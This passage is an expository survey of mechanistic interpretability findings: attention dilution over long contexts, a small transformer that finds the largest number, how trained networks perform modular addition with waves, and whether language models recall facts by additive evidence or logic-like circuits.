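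This calculation assumes that the rivals all have equal scores. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) proves that the critical multiplier depends on how many rivals lie within each distance of the top score. If all the rivals score m below the top, the critical multiplier is log n divided by m. A multiplier far below this leaves attention spread out, and one far above it puts all the attention on a single item. The best multiplier for Qwen-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, grew roughly as the square of log n or slightly faster on texts longer than those it was trained on. In a small model trained from scratch, the learned multiplier grew roughly as the square root of log n.

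The multiplier may have to grow even faster if adding items also brings the second-highest score closer to the highest. In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed keys scattered at random over a sphere in d dimensions. As n grows, more keys land near the query, and the multiplier needed to single out a few of them grows as n^(2/(d−1)).

Another remedy is to replace the exponential with a maximum. Sparsemax, for example, gives an item with score x a share equal to max(0, x − τ), where the threshold τ is set so that the shares add up to one. For scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the threshold is 0.25 and the shares are 0.75, 0.25 and exactly 0. Softmax would give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Adding a thousand more items with a score of 0 would not change the sparsemax shares.

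In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) tested a smoother relative of sparsemax, with a multiplier that each head learns to adjust to the length and content of the text. They trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens to look up values by their keys. On sequences 1,024 times as long, their method was 95.3 per cent accurate, compared with 26.7 per cent for Scalable-Softmax and 3.0 per cent for ordinary softmax. Without the learned multiplier, its accuracy was 9.3 per cent, so exact zeros alone were not enough. Scalable-Softmax did better at copying long sequences, and no method could sort lists eight times as long as those in training.

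Keeping only the k highest scores also limits the spread. But *DashAttention* (2026) shows that some methods of this kind reintroduce the problem, because they combine the softmax shares of several heads before choosing the top k. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) reports that rescaling the output of each attention block may also reduce the harm the spread causes.

Realistic retrieval is harder than these artificial tasks. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 0.6 billion weights on collections of 256 documents to output the code of the document that answers a question. The model chose correctly 95.8 per cent of the time with 500 documents, but 0.2 per cent of the time with 10,000, or about a million tokens. In a layer near the point where the model selects its answer, the right document's share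 of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total output shrank by only about a third, so later layers received a signal of similar size that came almost entirely from wrong documents.

Multiplying the scores by log n raised accuracy on 10,000 documents to about 17 per cent. When the later layers were also limited to 256 documents, chosen by the model's own attention scores, accuracy rose to about 20 per cent, matching a conventional search method built on the same model. In addition to the dilution, the original model got worse at ranking documents. The share of questions for which at least one head in that layer ranked the right document first fell from 98 to 8 per cent. The accuracy of Google's Gemini-3-flash, which had no special training for the task, fell from 95.0 to 16.2 per cent over the same range, but Gollapudi and colleagues could not examine its attention.

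Attention can also be too sharp. *SSA* (2025) describes how one input with very large values can take nearly all of a head's attention, whether or not it is relevant. A head that has to combine many items needs soft attention, though the same network may also need heads that pick out just one.

### A trained head that finds the largest number

Soft attention can carry out a rule that people would state discretely, such as picking the largest of several numbers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer with one attention head and no MLP, and they differed only in their random starting points. On average they were right on 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs.

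The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number raises its score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The score hardly depends on where the number appears or which number comes last. The head's other weights raise the logit of each number in proportion to the attention it received. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01 per cent of inputs.

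For the input 50, 49, 10, 3, the head gives about 0.77 of its attention to 50, 0.23 to 49, and almost none to the other two. Full attention to a number raises its logit by about 22 relative to the others, so this split puts the logit for 50 about 12 above the logit for 49. Softmax then gives 50 a probability close to 1, even though the attention is far from a hard choice.

The hardest inputs have several numbers close to the maximum. For 50, 49, 49, 49, the formula for soft selection gives 50 a share of 0.53 and the three 49s a combined 0.47, so the model still outputs 50. If the same scores applied to an input with a fourth 49, the 49s would get 0.54 and the model would output 49. A program that compared the numbers would output 50 however many 49s there were.

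Gross and colleagues also proved lower limits on each model's accuracy. The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but would be impossible for a large model. Shorter proofs use knowledge of how the model works to check fewer cases:

| What the proof checks | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
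| Inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Worst cases, based on the head's procedure | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof relies on a property of softmax averages. If the model is right on all the simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers as 50, 12, 31, 7, such as 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7, it is also right on 50, 12, 31, 7. The shortest proof relies on attention rising with the size of a number. It treats all numbers well below the largest alike, assuming each does as much damage as the worst one could.

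A model's accuracy doesn't depend on which proof is used, but the accuracy that the proof can guarantee falls. This is because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights, and the proof must allow for their worst possible effect. In the table of attention scores for every pair of numbers, each row is almost the same list of scores, which rise with the number attended to. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest one. In models where it was even more dominant, some of the short proofs guaranteed a higher accuracy.

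Small errors become a serious problem when a proof has to combine them. The score table is the product of several weight matrices. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix separately and assuming that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. In the trained models the errors mostly don't build up like this, but there may be no short explanation of why.

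"Attend to the largest number and copy it" is therefore a good description of what these models do, but the short proof based on it guarantees only 70 per cent accuracy. Researchers have since applied this proof method to small transformers that perform modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and related operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), more detailed explanations again gave better guarantees, and the method is hard to use on larger models mainly because people have had to write the proofs by hand.

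## How does a trained network multiply?

A weighted sum multiplies each activation by a weight that stays fixed after training. Multiplying two activations is a different operation, because both factors change with the input. The ReLU unit for AND, max(0, x + y − 1), gives the product only when at least one input is exactly 0 or 1. If x and y are both 0.5, the product is 0.25 but the unit gives 0.

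### Products built into the architecture

A transformer's attention heads multiply activations twice: queries by keys, and then values by their shares of the attention.

Many MLP layers also multiply values, including Llama's SwiGLU layers. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested SwiGLU and other gated units. The simplest kind, the bilinear unit, multiplies two weighted sums of the same input without any ReLU or exponential. If one sum is just x and the other is just y, the unit outputs exactly xy.

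Shazeer trained models of equal size to fill in missing text. Their prediction error, measured as log-perplexity, was 1.677 with ReLU units, 1.648 with bilinear units and 1.636 with SwiGLU. The bilinear units, which use the bare product, therefore gave about 70 per cent of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU. According to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families of language models adopted SwiGLU.

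A product can also work as an IF. c·x is 0 when c is 0, and x when c is 1. Unlike the IF formula built from ReLU units, this works however large x is.

Modular addition is the task on which researchers have most closely studied how trained networks multiply.

### Adding hours on a clock

On a 12-hour clock, 5 + 9 gives 2. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, and 2 is at 60 degrees.

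A network that places numbers on a circle usually stores the coordinates of each point, the cosine and sine of its angle. Adding the angles u and v then requires products:

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v

The coordinates of 5 are (−0.866, 0.5) and those of 9 are (0, −1). The formulas give (0.5, 0.866), the coordinates of 2. To choose an answer, the network can score each hour c by the cosine of the angle between c and this point. The score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.866 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock.

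### The first full account

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 at 113. The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 ReLU units. Its input was the two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

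Each number was a separate token, and nothing in the setup mentioned circles. Training still produced vectors that place the numbers around circles, as large language models partly do too. On a circle of frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves its point k/113 of the way round. The network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In Nanda and colleagues' account, it does the following for each one, with w standing for 2πk/113:

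1. It converts a and b into the cosines and sines of wa and wb.
2. It combines products of these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) and adds this to the logit for c.

The last step needs only weighted sums, because the cosine and sine of wc are fixed weights. The second step needs products of activations, and Nanda and colleagues traced some of these to attention. Each head divides its attention between a and b. With u and v as the angles of a and b, the share for a is close to 0.5 plus a multiple of cos u − cos v (with both angles shifted by a constant), and the share for b is 0.5 minus the same amount. The head's output therefore includes cos u − cos v multiplied by the difference between the two values. If the values are sines, this product is

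(cos u − cos v)(sin u − sin v) = cos u sin u + cos v sin v − sin(u + v)

and its last term is one that step 2 requires. Two of the four heads form such products, while the other two mainly strengthen the five frequencies. The softmax in these heads acts almost like a straight line. Replacing it with one slightly reduced the network's error, so the exponentials here were not selecting anything.

Several tests support this account. A sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explains 95 per cent of the variance in the network's 1.4 million logits. When Nanda and colleagues ablated, or removed, any one of the five frequencies from the logits, the error increased greatly, while removing everything else cut it by 70 per cent. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 units with formulas made of sines and cosines of one frequency and their pairwise products. This raised the error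 by 3 per cent and did not change the accuracy.

### Why one frequency is not enough

At frequency 1, the right answer scores 1, but the answers on either side of it score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. Choosing another frequency only changes which wrong answers get that score. At frequency 14, they are the answers that are off by 8, because 8 × 14 is 112, one short of the full circle of 113.

Adding frequencies separates the answers, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at another:

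| Answer is off by | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

If all five frequencies have equal weight, no wrong answer totals more than 2.59. For softmax to favour the right answer over the highest-scoring wrong answer by 1,000 to 1, a network with one frequency would have to multiply its cosine by about 4,500. With these five frequencies, a factor of 3 is enough. Training included weight decay, which pushes all weights towards zero and so discourages the large weights that the single-frequency network would need.

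*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed for a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in the paper's trained networks grew at about the same rate.

### Replacing the product with a sum

Some networks learn modular addition even when their attention cannot form products. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. One transformer learned the task even though its attention was fixed so that a and b always got equal shares. Attention then only multiplies each value by a constant, and the ReLU units receive only the sum of the two points.

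A trigonometric identity explains how it can work:

cos u + cos v = 2 cos((u + v)/2) cos((u − v)/2)

The same rule holds for the sines, with sin((u + v)/2) in place of cos((u + v)/2). The sum of two points on the circle therefore lies in the direction of their average angle, or directly opposite. For 5 and 9, the sum is (−0.866, −0.5), which points to 7 o'clock, or 210 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. On the clock, 12 and 2 also add up to 2, but their sum points to 1 o'clock, opposite 7. That is 30 degrees, which also doubles to 60.

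The network now only has to double an angle, and absolute values can do this approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU units compute an absolute value, as |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). With x = −0.866 and y = −0.5, the calculation for 5 + 9 is:

| | Result | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the doubled angle: \|x\| − \|y\| | 0.366 | 0.5 |
| Sine of the doubled angle: (\|x + y\| − \|x − y\|)/√2 | 0.707 | 0.866 |

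The point (0.366, 0.707) lies at about 63 degrees instead of 60. Multiplying its coordinates by those of each hour and adding the products gives 0.80 for 2 o'clock, 0.71 for 3 o'clock and 0.67 for 1 o'clock. The right answer, 2 o'clock, scores highest, so the eight ReLU units produce it without multiplying any two activations.

Zhong and colleagues called this procedure "pizza", because the sums fall inside the circle and the network has to work out which slice they are in. They called the one with products "clock". The pizza procedure has a weakness with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The points for 1 and 7 cancel out, and so do those for 2 and 8, so their sums hold no information about the angle. In general, the logits have the form

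|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

and the first factor is near zero for almost opposite numbers. Other frequencies compensate, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. With only one circle, the fixed-attention network was right 32.8 per cent of the time. With three, its accuracy was 91.4 per cent.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in this network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75 per cent. They also measured how each logit responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. In the pizza procedure the two responses should match, because the network uses only the sum of the vectors. The similarity between them was 99 per cent in the fixed-attention network and 33 per cent in one with ordinary attention. The researchers concluded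 that networks trained on the same task can learn different procedures.

### How ReLU units double an angle

Eight units give a rough approximation, but a trained network has hundreds. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that earlier researchers had worked out the ReLU layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the layer turns one into the other. They studied a fixed-attention network with 512 units and found that each unit responds mainly to one frequency. The unit's input is a wave with phase (starting angle) φ, and its output weights form another wave whose phase is almost exactly 2φ.

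The doubled phase matters because of what ReLU does to a wave. Cutting off the negative half of a cosine leaves a shape that is itself a sum of waves:

max(0, cos θ) = 1/π + ½ cos θ + (2/3π) cos 2θ − …

The third term has twice the original angle. Output weights with phase 2φ pick out this term, and the other terms cancel when the units' phases are evenly spread. For infinitely many units, the sum becomes an integral over all phases from −π to π:

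∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is the score from the clock procedure. The full logit also includes the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, because ReLU preserves the length of the summed vector. In a real network, each of the 512 units contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, and together they approximate the integral. Yip and colleagues found the same pattern in another 150 transformers. They also obtained useful limits on the approximation error without running the layer on every pair, using the proof method that Gross and colleagues had developed for finding the largest number.

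He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, identified the part of ReLU that does this work. They trained a network with one layer of 512 ReLU units to add modulo 23 and then replaced ReLU with other functions, leaving the weights unchanged:

| Function used after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| max(0, x) | 100% |
| \|x\| | 100% |
| x² | 100% |
| x⁴ | 100% |
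| x | 4.1% |
| x³ | 3.6% |

Guessing would be right about 4.3 per cent of the time. The functions that fail give opposite outputs for x and −x, while |x|, x² and x⁴ give the same output for both. ReLU is the sum of one term of each kind, since max(0, x) = ½x + ½|x|. The ½x terms cancel across the units, leaving only the absolute value terms.

The result for x² shows most directly how a sum can replace a product. Squaring a sum gives

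(cos u + cos v)² = cos² u + 2 cos u cos v + cos² v

and the middle term is the product that the clock procedure needs. The network adds first, and the curve or bend in the unit's function then produces the product. ReLU has only one bend, so many units with different phases have to work together to get a smooth result.

He and colleagues also calculated the units' combined output. With x² as the function, all frequencies present and the phases balanced, the logits for 5 + 9 modulo 23 are proportional to 10.5 for the right answer (14) and −1 for most wrong answers. The exceptions are 10 (twice 5) and 18 (twice 9), which get 4.75 each. These false peaks come from the same factor that weakens the pizza procedure for opposite numbers. If the weights are large enough, softmax still gives nearly all the probability to 14, so hundreds of smooth waves together produce something close to a truth table.

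A network needs many ReLU units to imitate waves. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, proved that a network with two sine units can do modular addition exactly for any fixed number of terms, because a sine repeats after a full turn. A similar ReLU network, with one layer and no biases, needs more units as the number of terms grows, and at least 83 to add 1,000 numbers modulo 10. No such network, however large, is exact for both sums of 10 numbers and sums of 11.

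### Do clock networks multiply earlier?

On the first account, a clock network forms products in its attention heads, before the ReLU units. McCracken and colleagues tested this by examining the weighted sums that enter the units in many networks with fixed attention, ordinary attention or no attention. In the first layer of all three types, a cosine of a added to a cosine of b fitted the great majority of these sums well. Terms that combine both inputs, such as cos(w(a + b)), appeared only in later layers of the deeper transformers.

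This fit is compatible with that of Nanda and colleagues, who fitted their units with products. They fitted the activations after ReLU, and applying ReLU to a sum of two cosines creates such products. The remaining disagreement is about how much the products formed in attention contribute.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued that these contribute very little. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and plotted the sums entering the ReLU units for one frequency. The points from both networks filled a disc, as sums of two points on a circle do. If the clock network had already added the angles, its points should have been on a circle. In both networks, the units were also most active when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as a sign of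 the pizza procedure. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable by this measure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock procedure is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

This is strong evidence that the ReLU units do most of the multiplying in both types of network, but the two types are not identical. Zhong and colleagues found that their logits respond very differently to small changes in the input vectors, and a shared disc does not explain why. Such changes produce vectors that don't represent any actual number, so two networks could treat every valid pair alike and still respond differently to these vectors.

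When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues gave the ReLU layer the vectors for a and b side by side instead of adding them, the points formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, rather than a disc. Flattening a torus in the right way gives the disc, so they regard the two as versions of one solution.

### Why training finds waves

Before training, each unit's random weights contain a mixture of all frequencies. He and colleagues proved that, with small starting weights and x² as the activation function, the frequencies in a unit grow independently at first. The frequency that starts strongest, with its input and output phases best aligned, grows fastest and eventually dominates the unit.

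Wang, Yao and colleagues derived the waves from the training data in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026). Adding 1 to a moves the right answer up by 1 for every b, and waves are the patterns that keep their shape when shifted. Weight decay then removes units in which no frequency grows fast enough. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues gave 10 per cent of the training examples random answers. Without weight decay, the network learned every example, including the random ones, and failed on new pairs. With a suitable amount of weight decay, it ignored the random answers and solved the new pairs.

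Training does not always lead to one clean frequency per unit. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, showed that a network with a single ReLU unit need not settle on a single frequency. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers, and only 34 per cent of them placed the numbers on clean circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

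### Several descriptions of the same weights

Researchers have described the ReLU units in these networks as multiplying sines and cosines, doubling an angle, or approximating an integral. These descriptions are mostly compatible because they differ in how much detail they cover. The claim that attention does the multiplying conflicts with the claim that the ReLU units do it, because the units would receive different inputs in each case.

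Some descriptions are closer to logic. McCracken and colleagues compare the procedure to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. On a 12-hour clock, the sum of 5 and 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer could be 2, 5, 8 or 11. The sum also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which limits the answer to 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists. A wave of frequency 4 gives every number on the first list a score of 1, and a wave of frequency 3 does the same for the second list. The two scores add up to 2 for 2 o'clock and to no more than 1 for any other hour.

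This is the soft AND that results from adding logits. When the modulus is prime, as 59 and 113 are, the lists have no sharp boundaries. Each wave favours a group of answers to varying degrees, and McCracken and colleagues call these groups approximate cosets. The procedure can therefore be described in logical terms, as "the answer is in this group and in that one", but the network computes it with graded scores.

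Replacing the cosine waves with square waves would make the units discrete. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) analyses idealised networks in which each unit computes max(0, f(a) + f(b)), where f is either a cosine or a square wave. If the square wave jumps between 1 and −1, the unit outputs 2 when both inputs are on the positive part of the wave and 0 otherwise, so it is an AND gate that outputs 2 instead of 1. The paper proves that both kinds of network become perfectly accurate as the number of units grows, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a network's units compute with graded values or with true and false.

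How researchers describe the network's computation can also depend on how they order the numbers. Earlier work on modular multiplication had found all frequencies in the trained weights, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a pattern appears when we replace each number with its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 6 is the third power and 4 is the fourth, their product is the seventh. The powers repeat after six steps, so the seventh is the same as the first, which is 3. Ordinary multiplication gives 24, which also leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. In this order, multiplication is addition around a circle, and the network uses the same kind of waves for both.

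## Do language models reach answers by rules or by adding up evidence?

Pythia-2.8b, an open language model with 2.8 billion weights, mostly answers questions about landmarks by adding up evidence. When it is asked which country the Colosseum is in, some of its parts raise the logits (the scores for possible next words) of things connected with the Colosseum, and others raise the logits of countries. "Italy" scores highest because both groups raise its logit. A program that followed a rule could instead find "Colosseum" in a table and output the entry under "country".

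### How Pythia recalls a country

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) gave the model 106 short prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Each prompt names a subject ("The Colosseum") and a relation ("is in the country of"), which is what the prompt asks about the subject. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so they could calculate how much of its contribution to a logit came from the subject tokens and how much from the relation tokens.

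They sorted the heads by their average contribution to the correct answer. In a subject head, the part from the subject tokens is more than ten times the part from the relation tokens. In a relation head, the relation part is more than ten times the subject part. All other heads are mixed. The shares below are averages over all the prompts, leaving out several components that lowered the correct logit:

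| Part of the model | What it raises for the Colosseum prompt | Share of the correct answer's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the Colosseum | 18% |
| Relation heads | Many countries | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both, with Italy favoured | 27% |
| MLP layers at the last token | Many countries | 30% |

The addition can change which token leads even within a single mixed head. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", one such head adds these amounts to three logits (the totals differ from the sums by a few thousandths):

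| | French | France | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "The Eiffel Tower" | 1.229 | 1.176 | 1.081 |
| From "is in the country of" | 0.305 | 0.416 | 0.347 |
| Total | 1.531 | 1.589 | 1.427 |

The subject part alone would favour "French", and the relation part moves "France" ahead.

Subject heads raise much the same facts whichever fact the prompt is about. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises "basketball", which Chughtai and colleagues call misfiring. When they applied a head that raises athletes' sports to the Colosseum, it raised "fight". A table lookup would not retrieve these irrelevant facts. They also affect the output. For the Colosseum prompt, the model ranks Italy first, followed by Albania, a country with no connection to the Colosseum, and Rome, which is connected to it but isn't a country.

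Chughtai and colleagues call a model's method additive if it meets three conditions:

1. Several components independently raise the correct answer's logit.
2. These components differ in kind, because they raise different sets of other tokens.
3. Their contributions add up to favour the correct answer, even if some components alone would favour another.

The second condition excludes a model that merely adds two copies of the same component.

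Every transformer adds its components' outputs before computing the logits, so only the claim that the components work independently needs evidence. Chughtai and colleagues took the outputs of the five most important relation heads on a prompt about one athlete and inserted them into a prompt about another. On average this did not reduce performance, so these heads were not using the athlete's identity. In the same test with landmarks and countries, one of two measures fell slightly. The researchers also cut each mechanism's direct path to the logits. On the country prompts, this raised the prediction error by 207 per cent for the MLP layers, by 710 per cent for the relation heads, and by amounts in between for the other two mechanisms.

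These contributions are not fully independent. A few subject heads attend more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city, so the relation controls how much they contribute, like the condition in an IF statement. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, one head attended only to the relation tokens but still raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, because other heads had already copied information about the player to those tokens. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked this copying, the head raised the scores of the same sports for every player. They expect larger models to contain more of these multi-step circuits. Their prompts covered only ten relations, most of which had answers from a limited category such as sports or cities.

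### Recall as a function

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe recall as closer to a rule. They studied prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", mainly in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million weights. When they decoded the residual stream at each depth, "France" became noticeable at layer 9, and "Paris" overtook it at layer 10. In their account, attention heads copy "France" to the last position, and an MLP layer then adds a vector that shifts the residual stream towards "Paris". They compare this to calling a function, get_capital(X), with France as X, and they found similar steps in models up to Llama-2 7B.

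In this account, the MLP layer works on the heads' output, so the layer and the heads do not contribute independently. But the function's result is still a vector added to a running sum, and one of the heads could map some countries to their capitals by itself. The two accounts are therefore partly compatible. They differ in how much of the computation happens before the final addition.

These accounts may also each be correct for different models. Earlier research on GPT-type models found that early MLP layers gather facts about a subject at its last token, before the model reaches the relation. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recalling facts than MLP layers do at that position.

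### A sum that behaves like an AND

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate additivity with a model that has to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. The model could memorise the multiples of 6. Alternatively, one circuit could add 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, and another could add 1 if it is divisible by 3, with a constant −1.5 for every number:

| Number | Divisible by 2 | Divisible by 3 | Constant | Total | Probability of "true" |
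|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +1 | +1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 8 | +1 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0 | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The total is positive exactly when the number is divisible by both 2 and 3. It is the same weighted sum as in the ReLU unit for AND, x + y − 1.5, but without the cut-off.

The size of the total carries more information than its sign. The total is higher for 8, which meets one condition, than for 7, which meets neither, whereas an AND gate gives 0 for both. If the model always outputs the more likely answer, this difference doesn't affect its answers, which would be the same if it had memorised the multiples of 6. If it instead picks answers at random according to their probabilities, it will wrongly answer "true" about twice as often for 8 as for 7. If the amounts being summed were larger, the probabilities would be close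 to the 0s and 1s of a truth table, as happens with larger weights in a sigmoid unit.

Like any soft AND, the sum fails if one part is too strong. If the first circuit added 2 instead of 1, the total for 8 would be 0.5 and the model would wrongly classify 8 as divisible by 6. Factual recall can fail in the same way if a subject head misfires strongly enough to put "Rome" ahead of "Italy".

Chughtai and colleagues suggest two reasons why training might still favour addition. Several simple circuits running in parallel need fewer successive steps than one long circuit. Softmax also exaggerates differences between logits, so small amounts of support for wrong answers do little harm to the model's predictions.

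### Telling a gate from a sum

A logic gate and a sum respond differently when someone interferes with their inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines three ways components A₁ and A₂ can feed into component B: as an AND, an OR, or an ADDER, in which each input raises B by its own amount.

To find such connections, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted version, such as one with a name replaced, and copy activations from one run into the other. Putting corrupted activations into the normal run reveals what breaks the behaviour. Putting normal activations into the corrupted run reveals what restores it. Chen and colleagues built a toy transformer with gates like the ReLU ones, and its outputs imply these effects:

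| | Loss from corrupting A₁, A₂, both | Gain from restoring A₁, A₂, both |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| OR | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| ADDER | 1, 1.5, 2.5 | 1, 1.5, 2.5 |

As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, corrupting one component at a time misses an OR, because the other input keeps the output active. Restoring one at a time misses an AND, because the other input is still corrupted. Chen and colleagues therefore searched for connections using both methods. They labelled a connection AND if only corrupting revealed it, OR if only restoring did, and ADDER if both did.

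They tested the labels on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They removed one or two connections into the same component and used KL divergence to measure how far the output probabilities moved. Removing a second connection made little further difference for AND connections but a large difference for ADDER connections. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, but this follows from the labelling, because a connection could be labelled OR only if corrupting it had little effect. The AND result is better evidence because the labelling didn't guarantee it.

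The labels also fit what researchers already knew about these components. AND connections usually came from components with different jobs, while OR connections came almost entirely from components with the same job. For example, an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, received AND connections from a head that detects repeated tokens and a head that records the previous token.

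*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) sorts pairs of heads on the same task by their joint effect on the final answer. Induction heads cooperated most strongly with heads that suppress the repeated name, but they and repeated-token heads could largely substitute for each other. A head can therefore be one input to an AND at one point in the network and also be part of an alternative route to the final answer.

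Chen and colleagues found that ADDER connections contributed most to the output on all three tasks, which covered names, years and grammatical agreement. But the proportions of the three connection types depended on the search method. Keeping every connection above a threshold gave nearly equal numbers of each type, while learning which connections to keep gave mostly ADDERs. The learning method favours connections with a large individual effect, which puts the inputs to an AND at a disadvantage because they share their effect.

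The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the corrupting search keeps many more than the restoring search, some ADDERs will be mislabeled as ANDs. Chen and colleagues kept the numbers equal, which is reasonable but doesn't guarantee that every label is right. So there is good evidence that these circuits compute mostly by addition, but no reliable figure for how many of GPT-2's connections are logical.

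### Backup components

Some ORs in language models consist of a component and its backup. In the "Mary and John" task, three heads in GPT-2 small provide much of the increase in the logit for "Mary". When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Eight backup heads had increased their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would predict.

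Gong and colleagues also removed the three main heads while holding the backups at their usual outputs, so that the backups could not respond. This lowered the lead by a further 0.57 logits, which is good evidence that the backups had been compensating.

If the main heads and their backups formed a perfect OR, the backups would make up for the whole loss when the main heads were removed. But Heimersheim and Nanda describe backups as lossy, and cite a measurement in which the backups replaced about 70 per cent of a missing component's contribution. The OR also describes what happens after damage. In normal use the main heads are intact, and their contributions add to those of the backups.

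Backups also appear in other tasks and models. In eight models from six other families, Gong and colleagues looked for components that became more important after others were removed. In all eight, adding these components to an incomplete circuit helped more than adding random ones. But across twelve tests on various tasks, the team's scores for components correlated only weakly with a separate measurement of how much each component compensated (average rank correlation 0.12). In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) studied small networks trained on algorithmic tasks such as sorting, and found that removing a group of early components together did 14 times the damage expected from their individual effects.

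### The verdict depends on the scale

Whether two components add or interact also depends on how we measure the output. A simple test is to add the output with both components to the output with neither, then subtract the output with each one alone. The result is 1 for an AND, −1 for an OR and 0 for a sum.

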